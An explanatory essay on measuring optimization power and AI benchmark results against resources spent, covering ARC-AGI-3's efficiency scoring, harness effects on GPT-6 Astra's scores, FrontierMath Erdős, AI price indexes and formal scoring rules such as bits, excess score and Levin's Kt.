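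The rule is adapted from a measure in robot navigation that multiplies success by path length efficiency. ARC Prize added the square because, without it, a system that needs twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that squaring penalizes exploration most, since every action a system takes to learn what the controls do counts in full.

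Only actions that affect the game count toward the score, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between actions, use tools and retry internally without changing its score. The rule therefore measures something close to Chollet's E, the experience a system needs, while computing is measured on the cost axis. The rule also penalizes guessing. Except for some introductory levels, ARC Prize accepted only levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts, so completing one is worth at least 13 bits against random play.

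Squaring makes the score very sensitive to the number of actions near human level and hardly sensitive elsewhere. A system that improves from 100 actions to 50 gains 3 points, while one that improves from 20 to 10 gains 75. Suppose one system finishes all five levels of a game in twice as many actions as a person, and another matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck. The first scores 25% and the second 40%, although only the first finishes the game.

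A level's score stops rising at 115%, which a system reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the person. The extra 15% can only make up for weaker levels. A system that gets the maximum on levels 1 to 4 can take about 20% more actions than a person on level 5 and still score 100% for the game. ARC Prize introduced this allowance in April 2026, when it also lowered the human standard from the second-best player to the median. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the second-best player's count, however well someone played afterwards. The two changes raised scores by about half a point.

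To save money, ARC Prize stops a system on any level after five times the human number of actions. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level that takes more actions than that would score less than 4%. But the levels come in sequence, so a system stopped on level 2 presumably never reaches level 3. In a five-level game, a system that would need six times the human number of actions on level 2 and match the human on the other four levels would score 87% without the limit and 6.7% with it.

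momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objected that the measure punishes any performance below human level and hides any above it, so that in practice it's close to a yes-or-no test of matching people. The formula supports this. The human standard is also higher than it sounds, because h comes only from players who completed the level. In the public games, testers played 342 times and finished 145 games, or 42%. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one.

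### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model each position, passes on its chosen actions and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every model and lets models keep notes between turns. Its Provider Adapter harness also uses the model developer's features for preserving hidden reasoning between turns and condensing long conversations.

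ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026 on 55 non-public games. The costs below are averages per game.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost per game, Standard | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
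| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

The same model scores 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on what it can carry over from one turn to the next. Under both harnesses, maximum effort was the cheapest setting, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns, and the model reprocesses the earlier conversation on every turn. Of the twelve runs, only the Provider Adapter runs at maximum and high effort are on the Pareto frontier.

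The choice of harness matters most when people compare models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. At maximum effort, Sol's run cost close to $20,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and Astra's cost $26,098. Astra therefore scored eight times as high for about 30% more money.

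OpenAI had already complained that the Standard harness understated Sol's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first, once the company kept Sol's reasoning between turns and let it condense long conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings if they are available to all users, weren't built for the test, and are reported along with the cost. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. His formula supports the distinction because it would count such knowledge as priors.

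With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The cap on level scores hides most of this advantage. Without it, a system that finishes a level in half the human number of actions would score 400%. ARC Prize found that a leading model that understands a game generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although it had expected AI systems to solve games long before they could match human efficiency. The yes-or-no pattern in the scores therefore partly reflects how the models behave.

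Astra was much further from the human level in cost than in actions. Its 99.9% run cost $342 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted. If the testers finished 42% of their games, as in the public set, and received their $5 bonus for each one, a finished game cost about $35, and Astra was roughly ten times as expensive. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, so the human cost is probably higher. If we count only the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain, a game costs 0.067 cents, and Astra is 500,000 times as expensive. The human cost therefore varies by a factor of about 19,000, depending on whether we count the person's pay or only their energy.

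ARC Prize's *Results* lists later ARC-AGI-3 scores of 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and, in November, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The list has no columns for harness or cost, which are now the only things that could separate these models on ARC-AGI-3. Smaller models released in the same weeks scored much lower on it. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, got 2.55%, despite getting 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2.

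### The same budget for everyone

Testers can avoid weighing resources spent against achievement by giving every system the same budget, as in the ARC contests. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, each entry runs offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, which is a very different test from running a commercial model without limits.

Epoch AI did the same with much harder problems in September 2026. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August of that year. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

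Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, solving 2 of 68 problems. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved five, at a cost of more than $220,000. An official run can cost at most $20,400, so solving two and a half times as many problems took more than ten times as much money.

A fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but Tyler's objection to time limits also applies to it, since someone has to choose the limit. Under a $300 limit, a system that could solve every problem for $400 would score zero. The same $300 buys more computing each year, so a model that scores higher in 2027 may not be better at mathematics for the same number of steps. With only two problems solved, one lucky proof would account for half the score. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by around the end of October, so many more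 were solvable than the first run suggested.

### The price of a fixed result

The opposite approach is to fix the result, such as a 75% score on ARC-AGI-1, and compare the cost of reaching it. Economists' estimates of how fast such prices fall differ widely.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) compares the prices of models that perform equally well on benchmarks. The price of a given performance fell by a factor of almost 32 a year for the most capable models and about 1.7 a year for the least capable. On some benchmarks, a significant part of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models. The paper concludes that scores should be reported with prices, because a better result that takes far more computing is a smaller advance than it seems.

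*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies the methods statisticians use for consumer prices to AI model prices from January 2025 to July 2026. A matched-model index follows the price of each model from month to month. It misses the main way AI gets cheaper, which is that companies release better models at similar prices. If a new model replaces a weaker one and both cost $10 per million tokens, the index doesn't change. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality and tracks the price of a fixed level of quality.

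With the matched-model methods, the logarithm of the price per token fell by 0.07 a year, or about 7% a year in price if these are natural logarithms. The logarithm of the quality-adjusted price fell about seven times as fast, so that price fell by about 39% a year, or a factor of 1.6. This is close to what *The Price of Progress* found for the least capable models, but far below a factor of 32.

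Some of the gap probably comes from the estimates' different starting points. The first system to reach a new level is often very expensive, as o3-preview was, which leaves the price of that level a lot of room to fall. A market-wide index also includes many models whose prices had less room to fall.

The estimates also depend on the unit. Users pay for tokens but want finished tasks, and the two prices are related as follows:

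price per solved task = price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Any of the three can change without the others. For example, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini on FrontierMath with far fewer tokens, but each token cost nearly three times as much on average. An index of token prices that ignored quality would have risen. If the price per token halves while a model writes four times as much reasoning, each task costs twice as much. *The Price of Intelligence* therefore treats the price per completed task as a separate question.

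The average price per token can change even when list prices don't. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of the language model Kimi K3. At low effort, newly written text made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the cost. Text the model had already processed in earlier turns made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost. At maximum effort, the share of this repeated text rose to 94.4% of the tokens, which lowered the average price per token by about a quarter.

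The share of attempts that succeed can matter just as much. On one of the coding tasks, the model, given only the original bug report, succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. If someone can tell which attempts worked and retries the failures, low effort takes an average of 2.1 attempts per solution. Low effort then saves money only if each attempt costs less than about 47% as much as one at high effort.

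## The same systems ranked under every rule

The rules for combining achievement with resources rank the four example systems differently. The table applies five of these rules. The last, bits at a fixed budget, is shown for two budgets. The ratio, log-ratio and excess scores come from each system's own run.

| System | Ratio score | Log-ratio score | Excess score | Bits per doubling | Bits at 2^20 steps | Bits at 2^40 steps |
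|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Rule | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Random Search | 1.9 × 10^(−5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Searcher A | 3.8 × 10^(−5) | 2 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Searcher B | 5.0 × 10^(−11) | 1.375 | 15 | 0.5 | 45 | 55 |

No two columns rank the systems in the same order. Searcher B appears at every rank from first to last, and Fixed Rule is first in two columns and last in three. Searcher A and Random Search are the only pair whose order is the same in all six columns, with Searcher A always higher.

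The ratio and log-ratio columns contradict dominance because they score Fixed Rule above Searcher B, which gets more bits at every budget.

The ratio, log-ratio and excess scores disagree only because the four runs had different lengths, which each score adjusts for differently. If we count every run as 2^20 steps, each score divides every system's bits by the same number or subtracts the same number from them. All three then rank the systems by their bits, with Searcher B first, followed by Searcher A, Random Search and Fixed Rule.

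### Changing the unit of cost

A step could mean one try, one arithmetic operation or one tick of a clock. The choice is arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect the ranking. Suppose we count half-steps, which doubles every R. Every ratio score halves, so the order stays the same. Every excess score falls by one, which preserves the order and the differences between scores, although Random Search now scores −1 instead of zero. Bits per doubling don't change.

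The log-ratio score does depend on the unit:

| Unit of cost | Fixed Rule | Random Search | Searcher A | Searcher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | infinite | 1.05 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| One step | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.375 |
| Half a step | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.34 |
| A trillionth of a step | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Counting half-steps moves Searcher A above Fixed Rule. The last row counts arithmetic operations, assuming each step takes a trillion of them, as it might when a program runs a large neural network on every candidate. Searcher B then ranks first and Fixed Rule last, which is the order of their bits. This way of ranking isn't much use, because it can put Fixed Rule first or last depending on what we call a step.

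A faster machine is different because it reduces R for only one system. If we measure R in seconds and Kennaway's desk calculator does the same job a billion times faster, its ratio score rises a billionfold and its excess score rises by 30. Its return per doubling stays the same, so that is the only one of the three measures that avoids his objection.

### Solving the same kind of problem again

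Suppose a system solves k separate problems, with the same bits and steps on each. Its total bits and total steps both grow k-fold, so its ratio score doesn't change. Its excess score rises sharply, because the bits are multiplied by k while the logarithm of the steps rises by only log2 k. On a thousand problems, Searcher A gets 40,000 bits and an excess of 39,970, about 2,000 times its score on one. Random Search, which also gained excess on the problem with ten separate parts, goes from 0 to 19,970.

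Two problems are enough to change the order:

| System | Log-ratio, one problem | Log-ratio, two problems | Excess, one problem | Excess, two problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Random Search | 1 | 1.90 | 0 | 19 |
| Searcher A | 2 | 3.81 | 20 | 59 |
| Searcher B | 1.375 | 2.68 | 15 | 69 |

Searcher B overtakes Searcher A on the excess score, and Searcher A overtakes Fixed Rule on the log-ratio, although all four systems work as before. We can avoid these changes in rank by scoring each problem separately and averaging the scores, but then we have to decide what counts as one problem.

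If Deep Blue has to optimize each game anew, as Yudkowsky wrote, its total bits rise with every game it plays. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* found it strange to say that playing more chess makes Deep Blue more powerful. It seemed less strange to say this of a person, whose games are all parts of one life they are trying to steer. But if someone uploaded the commenter's brain and ran it through the same universe 100 times, the upload shouldn't count as 100 times as powerful.

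The commenter's example was a robot that solves a puzzle with eight states, only one of which is the best. Solving it once is worth 3 bits and solving it twice is worth 6. The commenter suggested calling these totals the optimization pressure exerted, and reserving "optimization power" for the number of bits we should expect on a single occasion. This distinction is sensible, but a few trials may not reveal the expected number. A robot that nearly always reaches the best state could, through bad luck, reach it once in three trials and the second-best state twice, averaging 2.33 bits.

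levin (2018), in *A universal score for optimizers*, ran into a similar problem. (levin is a forum user who shares a name with the computer scientist behind Levin search.) The aim was a score that would make it meaningful to say that AlphaZero is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. It is Yudkowsky's B, calculated over an agent's available actions instead of outcomes. An agent with 10 bits does better than a bot that acts at random in all but about one of 1,024 contests.

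Suppose an agent names a number from 1 to 10, and the number is its reward. Naming 8 is worth 1.74 bits, because three of the ten numbers are at least as good. If the agent plays several games, tries to maximize the sum, and names 8 every time, two games are worth 2.74 bits, because 15 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 16 or more. Three games are worth 3.57 bits and four are worth 4.34. The score keeps rising with the number of games, even though the agent only repeats one fairly good answer.

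Vanessa Kosoy, whose own definition of intelligence draws policies at random, suggested a similar fix, in which the bot picks a random program instead of random actions. One short program always names 9 and beats the agent however many games they play. If the bot has a one-in-a-million chance of picking that program, the agent can never score more than 20 bits. Deep Blue's thousandth game would likewise add little to its score, because one program plays all of its games.

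### Choosing the budget

Searcher A's run has an excess score of 20, and Searcher B's has 15. If both get 2^20 steps, B scores higher, by 25 to 20. More generally, A's excess score after a doublings is a, and B's after b doublings is 35 − b/2. With A's run fixed at 20 doublings, B ranks higher if it stops before 2^30 steps, about a billion. B actually ran for 2^40 steps, and the extra steps found a result 32 times as rare but lowered its excess score below A's. Someone who publishes a single excess score can therefore change the ranking by choosing when to stop.

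*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that for systems that keep acting, such as a company or a thermostat, we also have to decide when to look at the result. If we know only which states are better than others, we can't average over time, because a ranking doesn't contain numbers to average. We could judge a system by the best state it reaches, which favours one that hits a peak once and then lets everything decay. Judging it by the worst state favours one that keeps things stable.

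Converting each state into bits makes averaging possible. But if we then add up the bits over time, the best system is the one with the highest total reward, and our original preference ordering has become a reward function. Alex Altair, who has proposed several measures of optimization, replied in a comment that he never adds up states over time. In his view, the quality of the later states makes the earlier ones irrelevant, and anything an agent wants to remember is part of its final state.

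### Several resources at once

The four systems also differ in program length. We assumed earlier that, compared with Random Search, the program is 3 bits longer for Fixed Rule, 10 bits longer for Searcher A and 35 bits longer for Searcher B. Counting program length as a resource removes both cases of dominance, because Random Search has a shorter program than Searcher A and Fixed Rule has a shorter program than Searcher B. None of the six pairs is then ranked.

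To rank them, we need a price. Let w be the number of bits of optimization we charge for each bit of program, and subtract the charge from the excess score:

| Price w | Fixed Rule | Random Search | Searcher A | Searcher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 15 | −2.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 10 | −20 |
| 3 | −7 | 0 | −10 | −90 |

Each price gives a different order. Levin's exchange rate is w = 1, and the plain excess score is w = 0.

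If we subtract the logarithm of the steps and the logarithm of the energy in joules, we don't have to decide how many steps a joule is worth, because a change of units would shift every score equally. We are still weighting the two resources, though, since a doubling of energy lowers the score as much as a doubling of steps. This rule also counts some resource use twice. If every step uses the same energy, subtracting both logarithms is the same as subtracting 2 log2 R, apart from a constant. That puts Fixed Rule first and Searcher B last, although the energy measurements add no information.

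A commenter under *How to measure optimisation power* suggested putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which one is left at the end. A contest doesn't require prices, because each system brings whatever resources it has. The commenter said this only makes sense if the ranking is robust, meaning that a much higher-ranked system nearly always wins. They also weren't sure it was useful for problems without opponents. Like plain bits, a contest can't show whether the winner had a better method or a bigger machine.

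### Conditions that a measure could meet

We can list the properties we want and ask which measures have them, instead of testing rules one at a time. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looked for a measure of optimization that uses utility values as well as their order, but didn't find a satisfactory one. A sequel in August 2023 set out six conditions for a measure that compares a default probability distribution over outcomes with the distribution that an action leads to.

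1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities don't make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to all the utilities doesn't change it either.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Choosing between two actions at random scores the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

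The sequel proves that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is the gain in expected utility over the default, on some scale. For example, the unit could be the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. This is a good measure, but it only restates expected utility. Another goal in the sequel was an interesting measure, one that leads to insights that utility doesn't already provide, and the six conditions seem to rule that out. This isn't a strict impossibility theorem, because "interesting" has no formal definition and the scale may depend on the utilities in subtle ways.

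Yudkowsky's bits meet conditions 2, 3 and 6 but not the others. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

AlexMennen made a similar objection to levin's score. Suppose one agent picks 0.9 from possible utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, and another picks 0.1 from 0, 0.1 and 1. Both score 0.58 bits, although the first seems much more successful. levin thought the two were equally good optimizers, because only the order of utilities matters when chance plays no part. AlexMennen answered that an agent that knew all its payoffs would pick the best one. Agents choose badly because they misjudge consequences, and settling for 0.1 takes a much bigger misjudgment than settling for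 0.9. I think AlexMennen is right about agents that face uncertainty, which includes nearly all real ones.

But higher utility isn't always harder to achieve. A commenter on the sequel compared getting a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. The job may pay more, so it scores higher under condition 5, yet the robbery could well take more skill. Expected utility measures how much someone wants a result, so it can miss the difficulty that bits are meant to measure.

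Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a measure that does not meet condition 6. It is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would do at least as well as the action did. This size is an information distance, like the one in Ortega and Braun's charge but measured in the opposite direction, from the default to the new distribution. For the antelope with two paths, taking the open path 94% of the time scores 1.09 bits, and taking it 99% of the time scores 2.33. Taking it with certainty scores infinitely many bits, so exhaustive search would again get the highest possible score.

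Including resources in the measure doesn't resolve the conflict, since none of the six conditions involves them. For systems that all use R steps, the score must still be the gain in expected utility on some scale, which can differ for each R. We can divide the gain by R, divide it by log R or leave it undivided and still satisfy the conditions, so they don't help us choose among these rules. Subtracting a penalty for the steps violates condition 4, because an action that uses a million steps and gains nothing would score below zero. We could instead use random search with R steps as the default. The zero point would then move as it does in the excess score, but the result would still be a gain in expected utility.

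Two other objections to bits still apply when we account for resources spent. One, from AlexMennen, is that merging similar actions changes an agent's score. Suppose three out of ten actions are tied for best. An agent that takes one of them gets 1.74 bits. If we describe those three as a single action, it gets 3 bits for the same behaviour and the same number of steps.

The other objection comes from a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. In its example, one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first is worth vastly more bits. Dividing by steps doesn't help, because each button takes one step. levin conceded a similar point, that a score that ignores computation can't show that chess is harder to optimize than naming a large number. levin suggested accounting for the length of the shortest proof that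 an action achieves its result. Dividing by steps alone would make the chess comparison worse, since naming the best of ten numbers earns 3.3 bits in about one step.

levin noted that random sampling can't measure a good chess player, because the samples would almost never include a player as good. For a 40-bit result, we would need about a trillion samples to find one match. levin suggested using a better player to sample mostly strong play, then correcting for the bias. Measuring an agent this way requires another agent at least about as capable.

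### What each proposal counts

The proposals also differ in what they charge for.

| Proposal | What counts as cost | How it combines cost and achievement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio score | All the steps in a run | Divides | How much did each step achieve on average? |
| Goertzel's formula | Resources used on each task | Divides on each task, then averages | What would a fixed budget for each kind of task achieve? |
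| Marginal return | One more unit of a resource | Divides the extra result by the extra cost | Where should the next unit go? |
| Excess score | The logarithm of the steps | Subtracts | How much longer would guessing have taken? |
| Levin's Kt | Program length and the logarithm of running time | Adds the two costs | How hard is the answer to find from scratch? |
| Ortega and Braun's charge | Distance from default behaviour | Subtracts, at a price per bit | When should a system stop thinking? |
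| Chess performance curves | Time or positions searched | Keeps them separate | Which program is better with a given budget? |
| Amortized cost | Training, spread over uses, and the cost of each use | Adds the two costs before scoring | Is the system worth building? |
| Chollet's formula | Built-in knowledge and experience | Divides | How efficiently does a system learn? |

Although the excess score is computed by subtraction, it is the logarithm of a ratio of achievement to resources, 2^B / R. It differs from the ratio score in measuring achievement in guesses rather than bits. Searcher B's 55 bits are only 1.375 times Searcher A's 40, but they correspond to 32,768 times as many guesses. Because B takes a million times as many steps, its ratio score is far lower than A's, while its excess score is only five bits lower.

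The curves keep the most information, because we can calculate every score in the first table from them once we know how long each system ran. In 2013, Yudkowsky asked people who disagreed about machine intelligence to write down their curves of return on investment, so that each side could state which curves it thought history had ruled out. A single score can't be used for this. Searcher A would score 80 bits after 2^40 steps and Searcher B would score the same after 2^90, and we couldn't tell from the score which of them was about to reach its limit.
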